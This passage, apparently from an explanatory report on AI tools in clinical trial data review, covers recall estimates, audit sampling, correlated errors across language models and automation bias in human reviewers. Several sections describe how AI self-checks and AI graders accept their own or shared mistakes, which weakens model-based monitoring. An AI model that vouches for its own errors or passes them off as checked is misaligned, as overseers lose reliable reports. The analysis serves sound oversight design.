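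Even when recall is measured on the right trial, the overall figure can hide poor recall for one type of error. Suppose 900 of 1,000 errors concern adverse events and 100 concern blood pressure. A detector that finds 99 per cent of the adverse event errors (891) and 84 per cent of the blood pressure errors (84) has an overall recall of 97.5 per cent, but 16 of the 25 errors it misses concern blood pressure.

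When Lu and colleagues reworded the labels in their synthetic trial reports, the versions of their checker without a language model missed errors mainly where a rule had to recognise the name of a statistic or connect two tables. Similar misses could occur in data review if one site used unfamiliar abbreviations or a new version of a form renamed a field.

A sponsor therefore needs separate recall estimates for the main types of critical data, taken from its own trial or a very similar one. Planting errors in a copy of the database is a cheap way to start, but the estimate covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

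### Twenty-five errors, scattered or together

Suppose the 10,000 records consist of 25 from each of the invented trial's 400 participants, and one of each participant's 25 is the week-12 systolic pressure, the primary outcome. If the 25 missed errors fall at random, about one of them affects a week-12 pressure. A reading 30 mmHg too low lowers the average of a 200-person group by 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15 mmHg, which is small compared with the drug's true effect of 3 mmHg.

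If all 25 errors are week-12 pressures recorded 30 mmHg too low, their effect on the result depends on how they are split between the groups. If all 25 are in the drug group, that group's average falls by 25 × 30 ÷ 200 = 3.75 mmHg, and the reported effect is 6.75 mmHg instead of 3. If the errors are split at random, one group will typically have about five more than the other (the square root of 25), which distorts the result by about 0.75 mmHg in either direction. The sponsor can't assume the split is random. For example, a side effect of the drug might make participants miss visits, and staff might then enter readings from the wrong day.

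Errors concentrated at one site suggest a common cause, such as a coordinator who misunderstands a form. If a site with 20 participants has 25 errors in 500 records, its error rate is 5 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent for the whole trial. A blood pressure monitor that reads low may do little harm to the comparison between treatment groups, because the site probably has participants in both groups and the shifts largely cancel. Unreported hospital admissions are worse, because the trial would then understate how often participants came to harm.

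An overall limit on the error rate can miss these differences, as in trial B. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023), another chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's practice guide, gives 50 errors per 10,000 fields as a popular overall limit, and limits of 0 to 10 for critical fields. With 25 errors in 10,000 records, the trial meets the overall limit wherever the errors are, but if they are all in the 400 week-12 pressures, the rate for that field is 625 per 10,000.

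### Better figures from the same data

Suppose the invented trial's 10,000 records contain 200 errors, and the supplier updates the AI tool shortly before database lock. The new version flags fewer records. The table compares the two versions on the same data.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 1% |
| Flags raised | 494 | 198 |
| Precision | 36% | 51% |
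| Records without a flag | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| Errors missed | 20 | 100 |

A status report would show fewer flags, fewer false alarms and a larger share of records without findings. Reviewers would finish sooner, and sites would receive fewer queries. But the number of missed errors would rise fivefold, and nobody would notice the increase without a separate test of recall.

A drop in queries can also be an improvement. In the experiment by Purri and colleagues, reviewers raised about one-fifteenth as many false-positive queries with the tool as without it, which would spare sites a lot of unnecessary work. But the total number of queries falls both when false alarms disappear and when real errors go unnoticed, so a sponsor that sees only the total can't tell which has happened.

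Other measures used at lock have similar problems. If AI drafts queries faster, the average age of open queries may fall, but that average covers only errors that someone has already found. An error rate can fall because the denominator grows. *Measuring Data Quality* describes two suppliers who find 10 errors in the same database. One counts fields that the system fills in by default, such as the protocol number, and gets a denominator of 100,000. The other leaves them out, gets 50,000, and reports twice the error rate. An AI tool that generates extra fields and counts them as inspected would lower the rate in the same way.

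The sponsor can guard against a bad update by running both versions on the same records and having reviewers judge a sample of the flags that disappeared. This would reveal many of the extra misses in the example, but not errors that neither version flags.

### Records at the bottom of a ranked list

A ranking can save time and still leave most records unread. Suppose 32 of the 640 adverse events in the invented trial contain an error, and reviewers have time to read 160 events. Reading in random order, they would find about 8 of the errors. If the AI ranks 24 of the events with errors among the first 160, reviewers can find three times as many, but the remaining 8 errors are among the 480 events that nobody reads.

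*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on choosing which AI answers people should review, gives a formula for the errors left behind:

error rate among unread records = overall error rate × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share read)

Here, recall means the share of errors that fall within the part people read. The error rate in the unread part is 0.05 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 1.7 per cent, which matches 8 out of 480. Once the overall error rate and the reading time are fixed, recall and the error rate in the unread part are two ways of stating the same count, so a sponsor shouldn't present them as separate evidence.

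As reviewers work down the list, they find fewer errors and may decide that the rest is clean. This is partly because the AI puts the errors it detects near the top. A mismatch it doesn't detect sits near the bottom among routine entries. If the supplier retrains the system on reviewers' judgements, the unread records contribute none, so the weakness can persist.

Reviewers could instead spend part of their time on randomly chosen events from the lower part of the list. This gives every event some chance of being read, but a small sample is weak evidence about the rest. If they read 30 events and find no errors, up to about 9.5 per cent of the lower part could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence.

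### Auditing the unflagged records

That 9.5 per cent comes from a calculation that also applies to records without a flag. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. So if auditors compare 300 unflagged records with the source records and find no errors, the sponsor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

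Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound for a sample without errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

Auditors need about 598 error-free records to lower the bound to 0.5 per cent, and nearly 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent. If they find one error in a sample of 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

A clean sample of 300 does not rule out low recall. In the earlier example with 100 errors, 9,586 records have no flag, and a bound of 1 per cent allows about 95 errors among them. That is nearly as many as the detector found, so recall could still be only about 50 per cent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1 per cent of all items are relevant, showing that the missed ones make up at most 0.5 per cent of all items guarantees a recall of only 50 per cent.

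To rule out three or more missed errors in that database, auditors would have to check roughly 6,000 of the 9,586 unflagged records. A better audit design can't avoid checking this many records. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the necessary sample grows in proportion to the number of unflagged records divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. An audit of a few hundred records can therefore show that a detector is failing badly, but it can't confirm a recall of 97.5 per cent when errors are rare.

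The bound also holds only if auditors choose records at random and recognise every error they meet. If they catch only 80 per cent of errors, a bound of 1 per cent becomes about 1.25 per cent. The sponsor must also settle the detector's version and settings before anyone sees the audit results. If the supplier adjusts the detector after a bad audit, the old sample can help with the adjustment, but testing the new version requires a fresh sample.

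Even fresh samples mislead if a team keeps drawing them until one passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this practice in legal document review, where teams sample the unread documents, resume the review if they find a relevant one, and then sample again. If the true error rate stays at 1 per cent, one sample of 300 has a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors, but a team that draws up to five such samples has a 22 per cent chance of getting a clean one. The sponsor can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and using a stricter confidence level for each.

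A single audit of the whole trial gives little information about any one site. In a trial with 20 sites and 500 records at each, auditors would need about 225 error-free records from every site to show that each has an error rate below 1 per cent. That is 4,500 records, almost half the database. Comparing sites statistically takes less work and can show where to look more closely, although it may miss a site whose wrong values look ordinary.

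Common sampling methods can miss a bad site. *Measuring Data Quality* recommends a statistically appropriate sample and reports that many organisations use the square root of the study population plus one, which is 21 for 400 participants. If all the missed errors are at a site with 20 participants, a random sample of 21 has about a one in three chance of including nobody from that site. The same chapter recommends quality control of all key safety and efficacy variables. In the invented trial, this would mean comparing all 400 week-12 pressures with the nurses' notes, a modest task that would leave no sampling error for the primary outcome.

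### Estimating what two reviews both missed

If two people review the same records separately, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many errors both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 80 errors and reviewer B finds 60, with 48 in common. B has found 48 of A's 80 errors, or 60 per cent. If B's 60 errors are also 60 per cent of all the errors, there are about 100 in total. Together the reviewers have found 92, so about 8 remain.

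*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives a short formula for the number that both missed:

errors missed by both = b × c ÷ a

Here a is the number both reviewers found, b the number only A found, and c the number only B found. In the example, 32 × 12 ÷ 48 = 8. Chapman's version of the method adds small corrections and estimates the total as (80 + 1) × (60 + 1) ÷ (48 + 1) − 1, which is also about 100.

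Only confirmed errors should enter the calculation. If A's list also included 20 false alarms that B didn't raise, the estimated total would rise to 100 × 60 ÷ 48 = 125. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of mathematical software, notes a similar problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody ever recaptures.

The more serious weakness is that both reviewers may miss the same errors. Suppose the records contain another 50 errors that neither reviewer could find because the database looks consistent and only the hospital notes would reveal them. The two lists and the estimate of 8 remaining errors would stay the same, but the true number would be 58. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that nobody can directly test the assumption that two sources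 are unrelated. The method underestimates the total when a case in one source is more likely to appear in the other.

In Bohol, the researchers found that two official lists of deaths depended heavily on each other, so they merged them and compared the merged list with church records. A sponsor could likewise treat two AI reviews based on the same model as a single list and compare it with a person's review. The method has shown limited promise so far when both lists come from language models. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that applying it to models that counted labelling errors produced valid but very wide intervals.

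### When a second check adds little

Two checks are independent if one missing an error does not change the chance that the other misses it too. If two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of errors, 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both, or 10 out of 1,000. If the two checks always miss the same errors, 100 out of 1,000 will get past both.

Real checks usually fall somewhere between. The correlation φ (phi) between their misses is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. For two checks that each miss a share q of the errors:

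share missed by both = q² + φ × q × (1 − q)

With q at 10 per cent and φ at 0.39, both checks miss the same 45 errors out of every 1,000, more than four times as many as if the checks were independent.

The value of 0.39 is the average correlation between the errors of nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave the models, which came from seven developers, the same 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then converted the correlation, φ, into a number of effective votes, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × φ), where n is the number of models. For nine models, the result is 2.2.

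All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Using models from different developers helped little, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli estimates that groups of people provided roughly twice as many effective votes as the models. Some questions were ambiguous, but the models' errors remained correlated on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

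Studies of other tasks have found similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of the questions may have leaked into the models' training data, but removing the suspect questions barely changed the correlation.

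These studies used models older than today's best, and none tested clinical data review. Newer models will probably miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they miss may be the same from model to model. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more closely correlated errors, even when they come from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models.

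A sponsor can measure how much its own checks' misses overlap by using a set of known errors, ideally ones that people found by comparing records with the source rather than by following either check's flags. Suppose there are 200 known errors and each check misses 20. If the checks were independent, both would miss about 2 of the same errors. If both miss 9, φ is about 0.39, and the second check catches only 11 of the 20 errors that the first missed (55%), well below its overall recall of 90%.

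### One model for cleaning, monitoring and the status summary

The overlap is likely to be greatest when the same model does several jobs. Suppose a sponsor uses one model to flag errors, select sites for closer monitoring and write the summary for the lock meeting. If the model misses the conflict between a hospital admission and a severity of "mild", it raises no flags on such records, and the affected site looks normal when the model selects sites for monitoring. The summary then reports few flags and no unusual sites. People at the meeting could count these as three separate reassuring findings, although all three depend on the same failure to detect a mismatch.

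Asking the model to check its own work may not help. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. When the models reviewed their own wrong answers in a fresh session, they accepted 71 per cent of them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the model had produced it itself. When asked to solve the problem again without seeing the original answer, the models made the same or a compatible error 79 per cent of the time.

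A related problem is that a model's estimate of the remaining error rate in a trial status report could be too low, because the model may accept mistakes it would also make. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of model and grader against known correct answers, which in a trial would come from the source records.

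A second check by the same model can still be useful if it works differently from the first. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that the checker may have different information, a narrower task or a list of past failures to look for. In the images study, Jin and colleagues got better results when they turned each disputed answer into one specific thing to look for. This caught 24 per cent of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12 per cent of the right ones. The check suggested for participant 117, in which a model extracts the hospital admission and a programmed rule checks it, is similarly narrow. It would still fail if the site left the admission out of the narrative.

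Using a different model may also help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in software code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent, which still left more than 40 per cent undetected. Two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models. Some of the records behind the same-model results were incomplete.

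## How AI suggestions influence reviewers, and when human approval is a real check

Pfizer, Saama and Octozi all keep a person between the AI system and the trial site. This works as a check only if that person would reject the output if it were wrong, but the output may already have influenced their judgment.

An AI output influences a reviewer if the reviewer reaches a different conclusion about a record than they would have reached without it. Agreement with the AI is therefore a poor measure of influence. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologist's diagnosis with AI help matched the wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI was also wrong,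 so only 12 changed from right to wrong.

### Good and bad reasons to agree

AI influence helps in the case of participant 117, whose severe nausea the site recorded as mild. A reviewer who would have skimmed past "mild" sees the flag, opens the narrative, reads about the night in hospital and sends a query. This is warranted reliance, because the reviewer had good grounds for agreeing. A reviewer can also have good grounds without rereading every record, such as careful tests showing that flags of this kind are nearly always right. A reviewer who accepts a correct flag without any grounds is right only by luck. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), deferring to AI can be right or wrong, depending on how good the advice is and what reasons the person has for following it.

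Participant 203's narrative reads, "Mild nausea the morning after planned knee surgery. In hospital overnight as scheduled." The AI flags the severity as too low because of the hospital stay. A reviewer who approves the flag without noticing "planned" shows automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to overlook what it omits, when other evidence should prevail. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls following wrong advice a commission error and failing to act because the AI gave no prompt an omission error. A reviewer would make an omission error with participant 118 if the narrative mentioned being "kept on the ward overnight", the AI raised no flag, and the reviewer therefore took no action.

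Anchoring is a subtler effect, in which a suggested answer can pull reviewers' judgement towards it even when they look at the evidence. A medical monitor who reads participant 117's narrative without a suggestion might grade the event as moderate, because one night of fluids was enough. If the screen already shows "severe" as the suggested correction, the same monitor may notice the word "severe" in the narrative, give less weight to the quick recovery, and agree. Similarly, someone who checks a handwritten blood pressure after the AI has proposed 148 may read an unclear last digit as an 8 when it could be a 3.

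People are more likely to skip their own checks when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained over-reliance on automation by how people divide their attention and found it especially pronounced under heavy mental load. The weeks before database lock are a likely time for such over-reliance.

### The Octozi experiment

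The most direct evidence on AI-assisted reviewers of trial data comes from the experiment by Purri and colleagues. Ten people with at least two years' experience of medical data review checked synthetic records from a cancer trial. After a ten-minute briefing, they reviewed one dataset in a spreadsheet for 30 minutes. They then took an interactive tutorial on Octozi, the AI platform, practised on records with known errors, and used the platform to review a second dataset of similar complexity for 30 minutes.

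Accuracy, the share of entries that reviewers classified correctly, rose from 45.3 per cent with the spreadsheet to 91.5 per cent with Octozi. The paper reports 36 false positives among 75 classified entries with the spreadsheet, and 7 among 224 with Octozi. The other counts follow from the percentages. With the spreadsheet, reviewers classified 34 of the 75 entries correctly. Given 36 false positives, a precision of 44.6 per cent means that 29 of those 34 were errors they correctly flagged. The other 5 were clean entries they correctly passed, and they missed 5 errors.

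| | Spreadsheet | With Octozi |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 29 | 96 |
| Clean entries reported as errors | 36 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 12 |
| Clean entries passed | 5 | 109 |
| Total classified | 75 | 224 |
| Accuracy | 45.3% | 91.5% |
| Precision | 44.6% | 93.2% |
| Recall | 85% | 89% |

On a favourable reading, this is a large gain for experienced people on a realistic task. All ten became faster and more accurate, and the least accurate reviewer using Octozi was more accurate than the best reviewer using a spreadsheet. The group made six times as many correct classifications in the same time (205 against 34). The more experienced reviewers tended to gain more, which would be unexpected if they had simply clicked "accept". The spreadsheet users' poor precision also has a parallel in practice. Of the errors they reported, 55 per cent were false, and Purri and colleagues cite industry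 research in which 51 per cent of medical reviewers' queries led to no change in the data.

The size of the gain is much less certain. Everyone used the spreadsheet first, so they had half an hour's practice at spotting these errors before they moved to Octozi. They then received more training, including practice with known errors. A fairer design would have trained people equally and started half of them on Octozi. The researchers, all from Octozi, also chose which kinds of error to plant.

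The spreadsheet accuracy is also odd, because spreadsheet users classified 41 clean entries and passed only 5 of them. They may have written down what looked wrong and seldom recorded an entry as clean. That would lower their accuracy without making them bad reviewers, but it wouldn't explain the difference in precision. The classified entries also weren't typical of the data. The team planted errors in 10 per cent of data points, but 45 per cent of the entries classified with the spreadsheet and 48 per cent of those classified with Octozi contained an error. Octozi lists likely errors first, which probably explains some of this.

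Purri and colleagues report no condition in which reviewers received deliberately wrong advice, which is the main gap in their evidence on automation bias. The detector raises false alarms, so reviewers probably saw some, but the paper doesn't report how often they accepted them.

Nobody has published the detector's flag and the reviewer's decision for each entry, so the number of correct flags that reviewers dismissed is unknown. The detector alone had a recall of 97.5 per cent, and the reviewers using it had 88.9 per cent. At its overall rate, the detector would have found about 105 of the 108 errors in the entries that reviewers classified. The reviewers found 96, so they may have dismissed at least nine correct flags. But the detector's recall was measured on the whole synthetic dataset, and the reviewers' only on the entries they reached in 30 minutes, so the detector may have done worse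 on those entries than its overall rate suggests.

The same caution applies to precision, which was 93.2 per cent for the reviewers and 77.2 per cent for the detector. Precision rises when errors are more common. The detector's own test implies a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent. At that rate, it would have raised about 4 false alarms among the 116 clean entries, fewer than the 7 that reviewers reported. The comparison therefore can't establish whether the reviewers improved on the AI's output or made it slightly worse.

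### What people do with wrong advice

Other fields have run the experiment that is missing in clinical data review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

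Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the drop in score on the affected cases was about twice that.

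These physicians have similar training to medical monitors, but their task was different. They had more than twelve minutes per case to work out a diagnosis, whereas a data reviewer has to decide quickly whether two recorded facts conflict. Half the advice they received was wrong, far more than a sponsor would tolerate. A lower error rate would do less total harm, but it might make people less watchful.

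AI advice can be more dangerous when evidence appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, rated whether the passages supported it, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

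When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own ratings rather than by random assignment. Still, the set-up resembles a flag with an explanation that quotes the narrative. For participant 203, the AI could accurately quote "in hospital overnight" to support a wrong flag.

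Experience gives some protection against bad AI advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of nearly 800 people in which a fluent AI explanation raised laypeople's accuracy in diagnosing skin conditions by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the advice was bad, while medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did.

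The study whose task was most like data review had the least expert participants. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and made four of the last seven wrong. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as two confused digits and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that were visible only to someone who understood the definitions.

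Those categories have close counterparts in trial data. A blood pressure of 184 instead of 148 is a digit error, a reading from the wrong visit is a value from the wrong cell, and a misgraded adverse event violates a definition. Trained data managers would surely do better than 31 per cent on severity, but the workers could see the source table, whereas a sponsor's reviewer usually can't see the hospital notes.

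Severity grading also involves judgement, which makes reviewers more likely to anchor on an AI suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), online workers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material shifted their labels towards a language model's suggestions. The study didn't test specialists, so it is weak evidence of how medical monitors would respond.

### Does a person's approval settle the matter?

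The first argument for relying on approval is that the reviewer is not the last safeguard. If a data manager approves a wrong flag, the site usually receives an unnecessary query and can reply that the entry was correct. Reviewers are also trained, the AI is often right, and the overall effect in studies like that of Chanda and colleagues is clearly positive. In the lung pathology trial, where the AI was wrong in only 2.3 per cent of observations, harmful changes of mind were rare. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some support from routine practice. It reports a trial in real consultations, in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the AI's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the trial didn't test what physicians do with planted mistakes.

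Human approval may fail as a check even when reviewers are careful. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, points out that human review assumes effective and consistent reviewers, which isn't always a safe assumption. The physicians in Pakistan knew about ChatGPT's weaknesses and were free to ignore it, but its errors still lowered their scores. *From model failure to system harm* describes another randomised study, of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them.

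Trial sites can catch only some of the mistakes that reviewers approve. A site can point out the error when a reviewer sends an unnecessary query. But if the AI wrongly rates a real discrepancy as trivial and the reviewer agrees, no query goes out, so the site has no chance to catch the mistake. A wrong suggested correction can also mislead the site as well as the reviewer. Records without a flag may never reach a reviewer for approval, so approval can't replace audits of those records.

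Human approval therefore protects fairly well against needless queries but much less well against missed errors. Missed errors matter more for a readiness decision, so a sponsor shouldn't cite the presence of a human reviewer as evidence that few errors remain.

### What a reviewer needs in order to say no

If approval is a check only when the reviewer would reject a wrong suggestion, anything that prevents that rejection makes approval a formality. *From model failure to system harm* cites work on oversight that starts from a similar idea and argues that a clinician must not only be present but also have the knowledge and mental room to judge, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene.

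The reviewer first needs to see the evidence itself, not just the AI's account of it. For participant 203, that means the full narrative, which includes the word "planned", rather than a summary that mentions only a hospital stay. A review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that users defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. Sometimes the sponsor's reviewer cannot verify an output at all, as with a proposed blood pressure of 148 that only the nurse's note could confirm.

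Reviewers need time to look at the evidence. In the Octozi experiment, they spent an average of four minutes on each entry they classified with the spreadsheet and about 80 seconds with the AI. The detector in the earlier example raised 414 flags per 10,000 records when 1 per cent of records were wrong, so it would raise about 8,280 flags for the invented trial's 200,000 values. Reviewing them would take 184 hours at 80 seconds each, or 552 hours at four minutes. If the sponsor allows 60 hours, reviewers will have 26 seconds per flag and will mostly approve flags because the explanation sounds plausible. Three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, so hurried reviewers might equally get used to dismissing them.

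Reviewers need the right expertise for the type of suggestion they are checking. A data manager can judge a date that precedes the start of the trial, but a physician has to judge whether a drug explains raised liver enzymes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more training was associated with much lower odds of automation bias. Attitudes to AI also matter. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

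Reviewers need more than a "reject" button to have real authority to disagree with the AI. When Beck and colleagues required some workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's, those workers rejected fewer values and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse, but the requirement is still a poor choice for a sponsor worried about missed errors. Software also favours acceptance if reviewers can accept a suggestion with one click but must type a justification to reject it.

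Reviewers also face pressure from management to meet deadlines. Purri and colleagues estimate that Octozi could save about $5.1 million in a large cancer trial, with $4.4 million of that coming from locking the database five days earlier. A reviewer who delays the lock over a doubtful flag reduces the largest part of that saving, so reviewers need managers who will accept the delay.

Good working conditions make it possible for reviewers to reject wrong suggestions, but the sponsor still needs proof that they do. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had the evidence, the training and complete freedom to disagree, but still gave up correct answers.

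### Judging before seeing the AI output

One safeguard is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. In a study that Columbia DBMI describes, participants, including physicians, deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming a view.

In a randomised trial of 70 US clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared clinicians who saw a GPT-4 system's analysis before giving their own with clinicians who answered first. Those who saw the AI analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who answered first scored 82 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources only. The 3-point overall difference between the two groups could easily be chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

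The two results are compatible. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and their AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians using it, so being influenced by its answers usually helped. Judging first should help most when the AI is wrong, and can be a disadvantage when the AI is right. Even when the AI is wrong, judging first is not guaranteed to help. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians' scores for diagnoses and next steps fell in 8 per cent of cases when they saw the AI's analysis after answering.

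If reviewers judged every record before seeing the AI output, most of the time saved by the AI would be lost. A sponsor could ask for this only on the critical data and a random sample of the rest. The sample also measures the AI's influence directly. If reviewers grade 60 adverse events, then see the AI output and change 9 of their grades, someone can check those 9 against the source records and count how many changes were improvements. The sponsor has to choose the events at random because a list ranked by the AI already reflects how it prioritized them.

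The reviewer's first answer must also stay hidden from the AI, because the AI's agreement is weak evidence if it has already seen that answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on published cases. The models were told to do their own analysis, but after they saw the clinician's list of possible diagnoses, the share of runs in which their list had at least three diagnoses in common with it rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent. When the clinician's reasoning was misleading, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average.

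### Planting wrong suggestions in a test copy

The most direct test is to give reviewers suggestions that the sponsor knows are wrong, mixed with correct ones. The sponsor does this in a copy of the database so that nothing false can reach the live trial. Participant 203's flag would be a good example to include. Each wrong suggestion should look just like the AI's real output, with a fluent explanation and a genuine quotation, because a clumsy fake would test only whether reviewers can spot fakes.

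Two rates matter when testing how reviewers respond to advice: how often they adopt correct advice after being wrong themselves, and how often they resist wrong advice after being right. Reporting both prevents a reviewer from passing the test by rejecting everything. Chanda and colleagues used a version of both rates and found them to be 64.3 per cent and 64.6 per cent, respectively.

Estimating how often reviewers reject wrong suggestions requires a reasonably large number of them. If reviewers reject 45 of 50, the estimate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 per cent. The sponsor should also report the rates for digit, timing and severity errors separately, because a combined rate can hide a weakness, as the gap between 82 and 31 per cent in the study by Beck and colleagues shows.

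People who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual, and a test in which half the suggestions are wrong may make them suspicious. Using a realistic share of wrong suggestions avoids that suspicion but makes the test longer. If 5 per cent were wrong, reviewers would have to judge 1,000 suggestions to see 50 wrong ones.

Such a test can also compare ways of presenting the AI output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong half the time. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in experiments with an invented diagnostic task, warnings made people less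 likely to adopt an AI's bias. A review tool could show how often flags of each type have proved right. A traffic light based on other models is riskier, because it may turn green for mistakes that the models share.

### Acceptance rates and overrides

Sponsors can track overrides, the suggestions that reviewers reject or change, at almost no cost because the software logs them anyway. The trouble is in interpreting the total. The acceptance rate depends on three things:

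acceptance rate = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the share of suggestions that are right, r is the share of right suggestions that reviewers accept, and w is the share of wrong suggestions that they accept. Very different values of a, r and w can give the same total.

| Per 1,000 suggestions | Good tool, careful reviewers | Weak tool, trusting reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 900 | 700 |
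| Right suggestions accepted | 890 | 690 |
| Wrong suggestions | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 30 | 230 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 92% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 70% | 23% |

A supplier could advertise either tool by claiming that experts accept 92 per cent of its suggestions. A high acceptance rate may mean that the tool is accurate, that it is persuasive, or that rejecting its suggestions is tiresome. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that evaluations of clinical AI should move beyond trust, reliance and acceptance, because these measures often fail to capture when the AI is useful.

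Override logs are better used to choose which decisions to check. If one reviewer accepts 300 suggestions in a row at five seconds each, or overrides halve after a software update, someone should check a sample of those decisions against the source records. The site's answers help in judging suggestions that led to a query, but a flag the reviewer dismissed never gets an answer, so the sample has to include dismissed flags too.

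### When accepted suggestions become training data

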